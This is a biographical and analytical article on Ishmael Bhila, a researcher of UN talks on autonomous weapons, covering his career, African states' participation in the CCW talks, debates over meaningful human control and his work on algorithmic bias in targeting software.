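# Ishmael Bhila: research on autonomous weapons and the states left out of regulating them

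## Education, posts and doctoral research

Ishmael Bhila is a doctoral researcher at Paderborn University in Germany. He studies how the states of the Global South (loosely, Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Middle East) take part in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, and what keeps many of them away. His main method is event ethnography, which involves observing the meetings and recording who speaks, on what and with what effect. The International Committee of the Red Cross (*Ishmael Bhila*) lists him as a member of the Stop Killer Robots campaign. He also runs a youth organisation, Virtual Planet Africa, which works to bring African states into the talks.

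### The weapons and the Geneva talks

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without further human intervention. In *Strained missions*, an article on the diplomats of small states, Bhila (2024) takes a similar definition from a 2023 proposal by the State of Palestine. He broadens it to include software that helps people decide whom to attack and automated machines that people still operate, because these also affect the security of small states. The technology is older than the debate about it. States have used air defence systems and guided missiles with automated targeting functions for decades, according to CORDIS's *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, a project report in the European Commission's research database. Bhila cautiously places the first recorded use of an autonomous weapons system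 in Libya in 2020.

States have debated autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Since 2017 they have met in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), but they disagree about its purpose. Most states want a treaty or protocol that would oblige them to prohibit or restrict the weapons. According to Bhila, the most heavily armed states come to interpret existing law and draft voluntary principles. That law, international humanitarian law, requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep civilian harm proportionate.

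The GGE and the CCW decide by consensus, so a text passes only if no state objects, while the UN General Assembly votes. Bhila sees advantages in both methods. Voting requires very little of a small state, but its diplomats may end up voting on a text to which they contributed nothing. Consensus forces every delegation to work through the substance, which he argues makes the results more effective, but a small state must then find people who can argue at a technical level.

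Events since then have weakened the case for consensus. At the CCW's review conference in November 2026, a majority of states favoured a binding agreement, AFP reported in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates talked informally to get around its veto (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026). Russia also refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, Løvold reported from Geneva in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The 128 parties settled on "elaborate" instead. Experts will report back in 2028 on an instrument that may be binding or optional. One refusal would have been enough under consensus, but other states also resisted binding rules. The United States proposed five more years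 of talks on optional guidelines, and two EU diplomats counted Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Israel among the other opponents.

Many supporters of a treaty would base it on meaningful human control, the requirement that people keep real, not just formal, control over decisions to use force. An officer who approves every target a computer proposes, without time to check any of them, has only formal control. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the British organisation Article 36 with making the idea central to the debate. Article 36 wanted international law to require such control over each individual attack.

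### From sociology in Zimbabwe to law at Portsmouth

Bhila's curriculum vitae at the University of Siegen begins with about a year as a project coordinator at Primson Management Services in Zimbabwe (2014–2015). He took an honours degree in sociology at Great Zimbabwe University in 2016 and a postgraduate certificate in international development studies at the University of Portsmouth in 2017. He then worked as a project coordinator for the education charity Ashinaga in Uganda in 2018 and for the Chatteris Educational Foundation in Hong Kong in 2019 and 2020. In 2022 he completed an MSc in international relations at Midlands State University in Zimbabwe.

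The earliest article on Bhila's publication list at Paderborn University is *Informal Street Vending in Harare*, which he wrote with E. Chiwenga and published in 2023 in *Interventions*, a journal of postcolonial studies. Its subtitle presents the thesis that postcolonial policies have confined the vendor to a precarious "subaltern" state. In postcolonial theory, the subaltern are people so far from the institutions of power that those institutions do not hear them. Bhila uses the word again in the description of his doctoral project at Siegen, where he asks how the debate on autonomous weapons shapes the understanding of "marginalised, vulnerable, and subaltern lives". He borrows the idea that some lives count as losable or disposable from the theorists Judith Butler and Achille Mbembe.

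The postcolonial approach does not fit diplomats perfectly, since a diplomat with a seat in Geneva, even an overworked one, is much closer to power than a street vendor in Harare. Bhila uses it more narrowly there, to ask how inequalities with colonial roots still affect who gets to make international rules, and to treat diplomats from small states as people with strategies of their own.

By mid-2023 he was a doctoral researcher in international law at Portsmouth, according to *Non-Western thought in negotiations on killer robots*, an interview by RSIL, a Pakistani institute for international law. He studied what small states contribute to the law on autonomous weapons, using decolonial theory to examine which states the law-making process includes and which it excludes. Portsmouth also employed him as a research associate in 2023 and 2024.

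*Autonomous Vehicles: Threats, Risks, and Opportunities* (2024) differs from Bhila's other publications of this period in its subject and publisher. He wrote the report with Peter Lee and Alison Wakefield for ASIS International, an association of security professionals. It shares the theme of machine autonomy with his doctorate, in which Lee was also involved.

### The move to Paderborn

Bhila went to Germany on a one-month fellowship at Paderborn University. In *Call for Fellowship Applications, Paderborn University, Project Meaningful Human Control*, Jutta Weber, a professor of media sociology there, and her project colleague Jens Hälterlein invited a scholar from the Global South for May 2024 to bring more non-Western positions into the debate on autonomous weapons. They offered 5,000 euros and travel costs, and in return hoped for a paper of at least 5,000 to 6,000 words and a contribution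 to a conference panel on perspectives from the Global South. They wanted someone from sociology, anthropology, or media, cultural or science and technology studies. The call did not list law, so Bhila's first degree suited it better than his doctorate did.

Five German universities were each to host one fellow. Four fellows, from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Zimbabwe, came to a working meeting in Paderborn in May 2024, according to Paderborn University's autumn notice *Meaningful Human Control* (2024). Bhila then stayed on to complete his doctorate with Weber.

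Bhila began his doctorate at Portsmouth and took it to Paderborn in 2024, though it is unclear whether Paderborn accepted a transfer or enrolled him afresh. According to the same notice, he "began" the dissertation at Paderborn, which cannot be right, except perhaps as a description of a new enrolment. The notice's English text is a machine translation, which may explain the slip. RSIL had introduced him as a Portsmouth doctoral researcher about a year before the fellowship, and he thanks Panos Kapotas and Peter Lee, both Portsmouth academics, for guiding the "formative phases" of his doctoral research. He had also been observing the GGE since 2022, and he finished his interviews with diplomats in December 2023, five months before the fellowship.

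Bhila changed discipline when he changed university, and his project seems to have widened too. At Portsmouth he was asking what small states contribute to a body of law. At Siegen, the project is described as a study of "socio-technical imaginaries" of equality and inequality in algorithmic warfare, meaning the shared pictures of the future through which people make sense of a technology. It covers the diplomats at the CCW, a wide public of journalists, academics, arms companies, software developers and campaigners, and the civilians on whom the weapons are used. That is a broad scope for one dissertation, and his published fieldwork has mostly covered the diplomats.

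He has been a research associate at Paderborn University since 1 October 2024. He teaches courses there on images of future warfare in games and interfaces, human agency in the age of AI, and algorithms and domination in global politics. In 2024 and 2025 he also held a fellowship at the University of Siegen, in a media studies research centre called "Media of Cooperation", which helped fund *Strained missions*.

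He does not appear to have finished his doctorate by December 2026. Paderborn's staff page lists him without a doctoral title and gives no end date for his post. But the page is undated and the newest publication it lists is from 2025, so it may not show recent changes.

### MEHUCO and its doubts about human control

The project behind the fellowship is a research network led by Weber called "Meaningful Human Control. Autonomous Weapon Systems Between Regulation and Reflection", or MEHUCO. Paderborn University's *Under control?* announced at the launch that the German research ministry was giving it about 2.25 million euros for four years from April 2022, so the original term would end in spring 2026. The network included researchers from Paderborn, Bonn, Hamburg, Hannover and the Ostfalia University of Applied Sciences, in fields from robotics and computer science to law and sociology. Paderborn's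 part dealt with swarms of autonomous drones. To reach people outside the universities, the network also planned a documentary film and "walkshops" for security politicians.

Despite the name, the network's leaders are sceptical about meaningful human control. At the launch, Weber criticised participants in the debate for always assigning agency to either the human or the machine. In her view, the norms and categories that people build into software also influence a decision, as do the surrounding networks and habits of use. In *Meaningful human control and complex human-machine assemblages*, Hälterlein and Weber (2024) apply this argument to a particular piece of software.

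Their example comes from the Future Combat Air System, a network of fighter aircraft, drones and shared data that Germany, France, Spain and Belgium were developing for use from about 2040. A demonstrator simulates how AI might help its operators find enemy air defences. The screen shows an aerial picture with a vehicle labelled as a Russian Pantsir-S1, with a probability of 83 percent. Small squares mark its cannon and radar, and the operator can click buttons to review or investigate the target. The designers intend the operator to understand why the system chose this vehicle before confirming it.

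Hälterlein and Weber do not think the design can deliver that. An operator who checks every object loses most of the speed that justified the automation, but without the checks has to trust the system blindly. The operator also learns little from the checks, because a square around the radar does not show how the software recognised it as a radar, or why the software attributed it to a Pantsir rather than another vehicle. With neural networks, even specialists cannot follow the process in detail.

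A busy street would make things worse. The software would have to pre-select objects, so somebody would have to set the probability above which an object counts as a likely target. Lowering that threshold makes the system flag more things that are not targets, while raising it makes the system miss more real ones. Either way, the threshold shapes what the operator sees before any human decides about the target. People also tend to believe what such systems show them, which is known as automation bias, and the studies that Hälterlein and Weber cite found that training and explicit instructions to double-check do not reliably prevent it. They point to the Patriot missile system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq War.

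They conclude that meaningful control is impossible unless armed forces give up the gain in speed, and that even then it does not seem feasible. The first claim is persuasive, but a treaty could settle that trade-off by requiring the slower system. Governments that expect to face faster opponents will resist, but this political obstacle does not prove that control is impossible. The second claim goes further than the evidence supports. One simulated screen and a set of findings on automation bias show that control is difficult, but not that no design or rule could make it good enough. People supervise many machines whose inner workings they could not explain.

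The group of mostly Global South states at the centre of *Strained missions* argued that weapons law should require meaningful human control, but Bhila's supervisor doubts that such control can exist. Bhila reports the states' demand sympathetically and does not address his supervisor's objection.

### The link to AutoNorms

Bhila is also connected to AutoNorms, a European Research Council project that Ingvild Bode led at the University of Southern Denmark. It ran from August 2020 to July 2025, according to the university's Center for War Studies. AutoNorms studied how autonomous weapons change international norms. Its main finding, which is consistent with MEHUCO's doubts, was that while diplomats debated in Geneva, armed forces were already setting their own norm through the way they designed weapons and trained people to use them. According to CORDIS's summary of the project's results,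 under that norm it is normal for humans to have a reduced role in particular decisions to use force.

Bhila's connection to AutoNorms consists of one blog post written with the project's leader, Bode, *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems* (2024). According to its funding note, AutoNorms supported Bode and the Siegen research centre supported Bhila. The post introduces him as a doctoral researcher with the Paderborn project. His Siegen curriculum vitae lists no AutoNorms position, and in the 2023 interview with RSIL he cited Bode and her colleague Anna Nadibaidze as he might any other scholars in the field. None of these records show that he was a member of AutoNorms.

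## 2023 and 2024: campaigning for African states to join the talks

### Virtual Planet Africa and Stop Killer Robots

Bhila founded Virtual Planet Africa and has directed it since 2017, five years before he began observing the GGE, according to his curriculum vitae at the University of Siegen. The organisation tries to involve young Africans in politics, development and international law. As a member of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, it concentrates on getting African governments to take a full part in the talks on autonomous weapons.

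The campaign dates from 2012. By 2024 it included over 250 non-governmental organisations and academic partners from 70 countries, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024). It calls for a treaty to require meaningful human control whenever armies use force and ban automated killing. Africa matters to that plan because its 54 states make up more than a quarter of the UN's members. Their numbers would matter most in the General Assembly, which decides by vote.

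### Why so few African states took part

RSIL interviewed Bhila about a month after the GGE's May 2023 session and asked him why so few Africans had attended. He replied that only 17 of Africa's 54 states had contributed even once since the GGE began in 2017, and he gave five reasons.

African governments had more urgent crises, including armed conflict, terrorism, the effects of Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine. Fewer than half of them belonged to the CCW. The draft report under discussion was available only in English, although by his count 29 African states are French-speaking. Most African governments were too poor to attend disarmament meetings regularly, and their missions were small. Zimbabwe had 12 people in Geneva, while the UN oversees around 560 treaties. Few African states wanted to build or use autonomous weapons. He named South Africa, Nigeria and Egypt as possible exceptions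 and said all three had participated fully.

Bhila disputes two of these reasons. He thinks governments that put the issue off until other crises pass, or ignore it because they do not plan to build the weapons, forget that others may use the weapons against them. He had already made part of this argument in a conference paper.

The CCW has 29 African parties and signatories, slightly more than half of Africa's states, rather than the 26 Bhila cited. He told RSIL that the treaty had 126 parties and four signatories, and that 26 of these 130 states were African. His totals were right at the time, but 26 counts only the African parties. Egypt, Nigeria and Sudan have also signed the treaty without ratifying it, according to the UN disarmament office's membership list, UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. No African state joined between the interview and the list's update in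 March 2025, so later accessions do not explain the difference.

In *Strained missions*, Bhila counts 63 Global South states outside the treaty and names Andorra as the only Western state outside it. UNODA lists 63 UN members worldwide that have neither joined nor signed, but that total includes Andorra and San Marino, so Bhila's figure for the Global South is slightly too high.

These errors are small, but the corrected figures help to weigh his reasons against each other. Twenty-five African states are outside the treaty, and if his count of 17 contributors is right, 37 had never contributed. At least 12 of those 37 were therefore parties or signatories, so something other than being outside the treaty must have kept them from contributing. Zimbabwe's small mission is a fair example of how much work each African diplomat has to cover, but Zimbabwe is one of the 25 states outside the treaty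 and could have attended the GGE only as an observer.

A written consultation in 2024 offers another way to test the five reasons. The UN invited every state to send the Secretary-General its views on autonomous weapons, which required neither CCW membership nor a trip to Geneva. The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) reproduces the submissions received by 25 May. Egypt, Malawi and Sierra Leone sent their own texts, and Nigeria and Sierra Leone signed a joint one with 12 other states, so only four of Africa's 54 states are represented. Fiji and Kiribati, two Pacific island states outside the CCW, also replied. Exclusion from the treaty and air fares cannot explain much of the low African response. A shortage of staff and a low priority for the subject, both on Bhila's list, are more plausible reasons.

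Bhila also recorded that five African states attended the session of 15–19 May 2023: Algeria, Cameroon, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and South Africa. Algeria spoke on the Monday and South Africa on the Friday, both very briefly, and the other three said nothing. This is hard to reconcile with his remark that the three African states most interested in the weapons had participated fully, since Egypt was absent and Nigeria did not speak.

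### Meetings that run into the night

Bhila told RSIL that highly militarised states often deliberately prolong GGE discussions into the night, because small delegations cannot send in a fresh team and eventually leave. Objections from small states then disappear from the final text, he said.

As evidence, he said that the final draft of the May 2023 report, which left out concerns about race and other kinds of bias, was written long after working hours. He also said that the United States sends several delegates, while some African states send an intern or nobody. He otherwise referred to his research in general terms, and did not name a state that had prolonged a meeting on purpose or a delegation that had gone home because of it.

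Other observers confirm that the session ran late. UN Web TV's *10th Meeting, 2nd Session Group of Governmental Experts* (2023) lists the last meeting as running from 15:00 to 18:00. Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023) reports that states adopted the report in a session that lasted until 1am. It also reports that on the Thursday evening the chair had invited a select group of states to a long private meeting about the text. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring group, reported more closed talks after hours when the CCW's members met that November.

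None of this establishes the motive. A group that needs everyone's agreement by Friday evening will often overrun without anybody planning it. Deliberately prolonging the talks would make sense as a tactic, because under consensus a delegation that leaves for the night gives up its chance to object. But for now the charge is a reasonable suspicion, and confirming it would take testimony from people who were in the room.

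There is better evidence that some states were excluded outright. Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023) reports that observer states, international organisations and campaigners had to leave the meeting on the Friday at Russia's insistence. An African state outside the CCW would have had to leave then too, however large its delegation.

### "Global South", and who will get the weapons

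The interviewer suggested that the division between Global North and Global South does not quite fit these weapons, since some southern states make them. Bhila called the term Global South "almost useless" for analysing the talks. In his view, it groups Russia, China and India with the states they oppose, although all three side more or less with the United States and Britain against serious regulation. He also rejected "Third World" as a colonial term and preferred "non-Western approaches to international law". He thought states as different as Türkiye, Pakistan, Palestine and Cuba all argue that nobody should impose rules on them and that their equality as sovereign states should be real. India makes the same argument, he said, but overdoes it to the point of contributing nothing meaningful.

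Russia is an odd example, since most definitions of the Global South exclude it, but the objection works well enough with China and India. A label that covers both India and Sierra Leone does not predict what a delegation will say about a treaty. Bhila continued to use the label anyway, including in the subtitle of *Strained missions*, where he narrows it to small states. That is a sensible change, because it separates states by power as well as location. Other analysts still find the broad term useful. The Arms Control Association's *The Global South and Autonomous Weapons Controls*, for instance, treats these countries' motives as a guide to how the negotiations may develop.

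RSIL also asked whether the North might acquire the weapons first and then punish weaker states for obtaining them. Bhila raised a different worry, that armed groups outside state control "can and will definitely" get autonomous weapons, because it takes little more than adding AI to an existing drone. More than 30 private companies were known to be developing such weapons by 2019. He expected the weapons to become as hard to control as guns unless states regulated their development in time.

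The mechanism is plausible, though "definitely" is a strong word for a forecast. It also creates a difficulty for any treaty, because controls on arms companies will miss much of the supply if an armed group needs only a commercial drone and some software.

### Blinding lasers and the futility of a ban

Bhila wanted governments to act before autonomous weapons became a problem, as they had with the CCW's protocol on blinding laser weapons. He added that a complete ban was already "an exercise in futility" because production, testing and use of the weapons had gone too far.

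Taken literally, the two statements conflict. The laser protocol is a ban, and it is an attractive precedent because states agreed on it early. If it is too late to ban autonomous weapons, that precedent is much less useful. The statements are easier to reconcile if Bhila was using lasers as a lesson about timing. The protocol also prohibits only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies may still use lasers to aim weapons or measure distances. States could treat autonomous weapons similarly, banning the worst kinds and regulating the rest.

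That is compatible with the aims of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, which writes approvingly of proposals to prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control or that target people directly, and to regulate others. Bhila said that civil society had "relatively failed" to stigmatise autonomous weapons, which the public had learned to see as "sexy".

He was also unsure whether southern states would organise in time. Asked if they could prevent rules that permit the weapons, he said "Yes, and no". Most of them treated the matter as a future problem, and he feared that they would unite only after the weapons had done visible harm. He compared this to the 2011 intervention in Libya, which its supporters justified by the "responsibility to protect", the doctrine that other states should act when a government fails to protect its people from atrocities. Bhila sits on the steering committee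 of the International Coalition for the Responsibility to Protect, so he evidently supports the doctrine but objects to what governments have done in its name.

### The claim about Libya

Libya was also his main evidence that autonomous weapons already threaten Africa. Early in the interview he said that the first such weapon had been used "against Libya". Later he said, more specifically, that Libya was the first country where anyone used the Kargu-2, a drone made by the Turkish company STM, and that UN experts had described it as having fully autonomous functions.

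This is weaker support than it first appears, because by Bhila's own account the experts were describing the drone's functions. A drone that can choose a target by itself can also attack one that a person has chosen, so its presence in Libya does not show whether it chose its own targets there. "Against Libya" is also misleading, because it suggests an attack on the state, while his later statement only places the weapon in the country. In the later *Strained missions*, Bhila softened the claim to what "is believed".

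Whether the use in Libya was the first also depends on the definition. Several governments told the United Nations that automatic air and missile defences should not count as lethal autonomous weapons. If they do count, the first use came decades before Libya. Bhila's argument does not depend on Libya being first, since what matters to African governments is whether armies and armed groups are bringing such weapons to the continent.

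### Two submissions to the United Nations

Bhila has put his case to the UN in writing twice. In 2023 he was the sole author of Virtual Planet Africa's submission to the Human Rights Council's advisory committee, which was studying how new military technologies affect human rights.

The second submission, dated 16 May 2024, went into the Secretary-General's report. Bhila wrote it with E. Madzimure and A. A. Kehinde for Virtual Planet Africa, the Zimbabwean section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, and the Cultural Youth Movement Education Foundation. They asked for a legally binding instrument with a "two-tier" structure, which Bhila's remarks about lasers and bans had implied a year earlier.

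The first tier would ban weapons that operate without meaningful human control, behave unpredictably, or cannot tell civilians from military targets. It would also ban any weapon that its user cannot shut down, that can change its own goals after deployment, or that contains algorithmic bias. The second tier would regulate all other autonomous weapons by limiting the area, duration and scale of an operation and the types of target. Armies would have to train their personnel, supervise the weapons throughout their life and keep a clear chain of command.

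Four days later, the Women's International League asked in its own submission for a treaty to prohibit the development, production and use of all autonomous weapons. This went further than the text its Zimbabwean section had just signed, which would permit some of them.

Bhila and his co-authors take two different positions on whether autonomous weapons may be used against people. In their discussion of international humanitarian law, they suggest that no one should use them against human beings. But their list of prohibitions covers only weapons that target humans "without the input of a human operator". The first rule would let an autonomous weapon attack a radar station but never a soldier, while the second would also allow an attack on the soldier if an operator had some part in the decision. States negotiating a treaty would have to choose between these rules, and the second would leave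 them arguing about how much input is enough.

The paper's most distinctive proposals concern trade and testing. It proposes forbidding states and companies to test autonomous weapons in active combat zones in fragile communities, and allowing security assistance only with weapons whose effects are already known from tests elsewhere. This addresses an African fear that foreign armies will use counterterrorism missions to test weapons. The paper also proposes prosecuting developers who sell to armed groups. That might deter companies, but it would not stop home-made drones like the one Bhila described to RSIL.

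Another of their rules, which would allow sales only to states that already have national ethical guidelines for the weapons, could hurt the states they want to protect. Most small states of the Global South have no policies on emerging technologies, as Bhila points out in *Strained missions*, while the United States, China and France do. Until the small states adopted guidelines, the rule would limit legal sales to richer countries, which is close to what RSIL's interviewer had worried about. The authors may consider this acceptable if it means fewer weapons in Africa, but they do not discuss it.

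### African participation since 2024

African governments have become more active since Bhila's count. In April 2024 Sierra Leone hosted a conference of ECOWAS, the Economic Community of West African States, the first African meeting on autonomous weapons. Participants called for a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *ECOWAS states adopt Freetown Communiqué*. A regional meeting avoids the membership problem because ECOWAS includes states that do not belong to the CCW, such as Ghana and the Gambia. The African Group at the UN scheduled a two-hour meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva for 29 October 2025, according to the United Nations' *African Group meeting on Autonomous Weapons Systems (AWS)* (2025).

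During the week of the GGE's March 2026 session, the number of states supporting negotiations on the basis of the chair's draft text rose from just over 40 to more than 70. A group of African states was among those that joined, Varella (2026) reported. In May 2023, Bhila had heard two short African statements in five days. It is hard to say how much Virtual Planet Africa, one small organisation in a coalition of hundreds, contributed to the change, but by March 2026 African governments were doing what it had been asking of them.

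## 2024 and 2025: algorithmic bias in weapons and targeting software

African delegations said very little at the GGE's May 2023 session, but other states raised the problem of algorithmic bias, which could badly affect Africans. Algorithmic bias is systematic error in a computer system that affects some groups of people more than others. In a 2024 article in *Digital War*, Bhila argues that states have warned the GGE about this bias for years and that the group's reports barely reflect the warnings.

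He analysed 73 working papers, submissions and proposals that the group received between 2017 and 2023, along with delegates' statements in its meetings. He noted when states raised bias and how others reacted. Then he checked whether the chair's reports addressed it, and how much importance they gave it compared with other risks. He left out weapons that attack only military objects, and he took no position on whether autonomous weapons should be legal.

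### The disputes over wording in 2019 and 2023

On 17 May 2023 the group discussed a draft paragraph that mentioned "unintended bias" in passing. The Philippine delegate asked for a clearer reference to racial and gender bias, and the Canadian delegate wanted to name ethnicity, gender, age and disability. Costa Rica, Panama and Mexico supported them. Mexico's delegate also wanted states to prevent bias, not just mitigate it. The next day's draft left out race. The final report encourages measures to "reduce unintended bias in artificial intelligence capabilities" but includes none of the stronger language these delegates proposed.

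In 2019, the group had also kept a technical reference to bias but dropped a reference to the people it might harm. Bhila quotes the legal scholar Thompson Chengeta, who wrote that an early version of that year's report included a paragraph warning that autonomous armed drones could worsen racial and gender discrimination. No state contested the paragraph in the discussion, but it was missing from the version delegates received that evening. South Africa and Canada asked why, but nobody restored it. The 2019 report still listed possible bias in datasets as a matter to clarify.

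Bhila blames the highly militarised states, which he thinks control the discussions and their outcome. Their submissions cover proliferation, accidents and terrorists, but almost never race or gender. He also cites a 2017 paper in which the United States wanted prohibitions to address "intentional wrongdoing" and described unintended consequences as accidents or malfunctions. He objects that, by this logic, nobody would be responsible for a weapon that was unintentionally racist.

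Bhila gives better evidence of the pattern than of who caused it, and he does not identify the delegation that wanted either passage removed. The division between strong and weak states is also less clear than he suggests. Canada argued for explicit language in both years, but it also co-signed a 2022 paper that he cites as an example of the militarised states' priorities. Germany, Belgium and New Zealand were among nine states that wanted a framework to address data bias.

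Eight states, including Argentina, Nigeria, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, went further in a draft treaty text they called "Protocol VI". It would require each party to ensure that its weapons "do not rely on datasets that can perpetuate or amplify social biases". This is much stronger than anything in the GGE's reports, but it would be hard to apply. Almost any large dataset about people *can* amplify a social bias, so the rule would exclude most software trained on such data if read strictly. Under a more lenient reading, a developer could clean up the dataset and still build a biased weapon, because bias has other sources too.

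Caribbean governments had less trouble agreeing on the wording when they met on their own in September 2023. Their declaration states that autonomous weapons should not deepen discrimination based on race, ethnicity, nationality, religion, gender or age, among other grounds. This supports Bhila's view that the forum affects what the text includes.

### Three kinds of bias, and the word for a son

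Bhila divides bias into three kinds, following a 1996 paper by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum. Preexisting bias comes from society. If an army has long treated one ethnic group as suspicious, any software trained on its records will reproduce that bias. Technical bias comes from the limits of the machine or its design, such as a camera that captures dark skin poorly. Emergent bias appears when people use a system in a place or for a purpose its designers did not have in mind.

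His most original example is a translation error involving Ndau, a language some Zimbabweans speak. When he entered *mukororo*, the Ndau word for "son", in Google Translate, the tool treated it as Shona, the country's dominant language, and returned "thief". The Shona word for thief is *gororo*. Mistaking a word from a smaller language for one from a larger language is a technical fault, but it would become emergent bias if an army relied on the tool among Ndau speakers.

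This mistake could lead to an attack, though Bhila does not describe how. Suppose an army monitors telephone calls in a Ndau-speaking district. One program transcribes a mother's call, labels the language as Shona and translates her word for her son as "thief". A second program counts suspicious words and raises the son's threat score. A third puts everyone with a high score on a list for an analyst, who sees the score and perhaps an English transcript, and would have to know Ndau to catch the error. An autonomous weapon using the same list could attack the son without an analyst reviewing his case.

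One mistranslated word would probably not be enough, since armies may not attack people for theft and other errors would also have to raise the score. But Bhila also cites a 2017 case in which Facebook's software translated an Arabic "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested the Palestinian man who had posted it.

### Whether slow correction makes bias the graver problem

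Bhila argues that bias poses a greater challenge than proliferation, accidental deaths or terrorists' access to the weapons, because correcting a discriminatory algorithm takes longer than apologising for an occasional mistake. This reasoning does not support the ranking, because it compares correcting bias with apologising for mistakes. An army can apologise for a biased weapon just as quickly, and an apology does not undo an accidental death. Proliferation may be the slowest to reverse, because weapons are hard to recall once armed groups have learned to build them.

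In the body of the article, he words the claim more carefully, as a challenge to the developers' *justifications* for using the weapons. That version is stronger. Supporters of autonomous weapons often promise precision, and a weapon that is precise on average can still have an occasional accident. But with a bias, every copy of the software repeats the same error against the same kind of people. A good average can hide this completely if those people make up a small part of the test data.

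The evidence that bias is corrected slowly comes from consumer products. After Google Photos labelled a Black couple as gorillas, Google removed the label, but years later it still had no real solution. Google Translate turned a gender-neutral Indonesian sentence about a doctor into "he is a doctor" in a 2021 study, and Bhila got the same result in 2023. These cases show that a rich company may leave a known fault in place for years, though perhaps because the fault did it little harm. An army could withdraw a faulty weapon in a day if it knew about the fault, but it would find out less easily than a company whose users can complain, because people killed in error cannot report the mistake.

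The best-known figures he cites also come from civilian software. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that classified faces by gender. It misclassified darker-skinned women 34.7% of the time and lighter-skinned men 0.8% of the time. Classifying faces by gender is easier than recognising a particular person and has little to do with recognising a combatant. The products are also more than eight years old, so the figures do not reliably indicate the error rate of a weapon in 2026.

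A 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is more relevant, because it tested the identification of individuals. By Bhila's account, it found high error rates for people from East and West Africa and for East Asians. Algorithms made in China did well with East Asian faces but misidentified African Americans and American Indians. This supports his warning about exporting weapons to places unlike those where developers trained them. But it also suggests that better data can fix much of the problem, which counts against his claim about correction.

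The civilian evidence still matters because armies use civilian technology, as Ukraine was doing with Clearview AI's facial recognition software by 2022. But Bhila sometimes goes well beyond his evidence. He imagines a robot coming across young men in an African community who are wrestling and shouting insults for fun, and he calls the chance that it would profile them as combatants "extremely high", though no test supports that estimate.

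The weakest example is the French airstrike on a wedding in Mali in 2021. Bhila writes that the killings resulted from "relying on AI" to tell friend from enemy, but he gives no source for this. Elsewhere he cites an investigation by Stoke White Investigations, but reports only that a Reaper drone supplied wrong information and that the French army mistook wedding guests for insurgents. A crew flies the Reaper remotely, and its video feed is not evidence of AI. The strike does show that people can misread a social gathering from far away, with or without software.

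### Four stages of a targeting system

In September 2024, Bhila returned to the subject in a post written with Ingvild Bode of AutoNorms for the ICRC's law and policy blog. The post covers decision support systems, software that analyses data and makes recommendations, such as possible targets, to a human decision-maker. They locate the three kinds of bias at different stages in the life of such a system.

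Bias can enter at the first stage, in the data. Some bias is explicit, such as stereotyped language or images, but more often a dataset contains too many examples of one group and too few of another. Developers add more bias when they discard data points that seem unimportant or decide which characteristics mark a terrorist suspect. For example, a developer might assume that any devout Muslim is "extreme". Bode and Bhila add that armed forces do not let outsiders see these datasets or the assumptions in them.

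In the next stage, design and development, people label the training examples and judge the system's outputs, often with prejudices they do not notice. The software may also recognise rare categories less reliably than common ones, a problem engineers call class imbalance. Developers can compensate by adding artificial examples of the rare category. The post describes overfitting as sorting people into categories that are too rough, but engineers usually mean nearly the opposite, that a model has learned the quirks of its training data so closely that it fails on new cases. War produces both class imbalance and overfitting because battles are chaotic and good training data is scarce.

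Their real-world example is the American Project Maven, which initially helped label data for the campaign against Islamic State. Its developers therefore had particular groups of people in mind from the start. That is a good reason to test the system on other populations, but it does not show that the system was biased.

When the system is in use, automation bias can lead an operator to accept a biased recommendation that they would have rejected from a colleague. The system's mistakes can also feed back into its data. In the post's example, software repeatedly flags people of one gender and appearance from one neighbourhood, and then learns to classify everyone who fits that description as a threat.

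An error in targeting software can produce data that seems to support it. Suppose one man in ten is a fighter in each of two neighbourhoods, but the software wrongly rates the first as more dangerous, so the army makes 80 checks there and 20 in the second. It finds eight fighters in the first and two in the second. The totals alone would suggest that the first neighbourhood has four times as many fighters, although the rates are identical. The distortion is worse if the army counts everyone it kills as a fighter, because even false alarms are then treated as evidence that the software was right.

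The last stage, review after use, is the chance to break this loop, because the results of any bias that reviewers miss become the data for later decisions. Bode and Bhila cite research which found that people can pick up a system's bias and keep applying it after they stop using the system. They briefly suggest more awareness, standard methods for developing systems after use, and unspecified strategies to mitigate bias.

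In his *Digital War* article, Bhila regrets that existing international humanitarian law does not address algorithmic bias, but in the post he and Bode argue that it already prohibits "adverse distinction" by race, sex, religion and similar criteria, and that a bias can be unlawful without being intended. The two positions are compatible if the law forbids the discrimination but gives developers no instructions about data or testing. However, one of the two rules Bode and Bhila cite is a poor fit for unintended bias, because Article 85 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions treats apartheid and similar practices as grave breaches only when committed wilfully.

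### "Unintended", "harmful" or "algorithmic" bias

States were still arguing about the wording after Bhila's article came out. The InterAgency Institute's *Human control, bias and risk* (2025), funded by Stop Killer Robots, studied transcripts from the 2024 sessions of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems. It identified bias as one of three subjects on which the talks were deadlocked. Under the GGE's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from December of that year, states should "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, unintended bias, including bias in data sets". A separate line covers automation bias, and neither provision mentions race, gender or disability.

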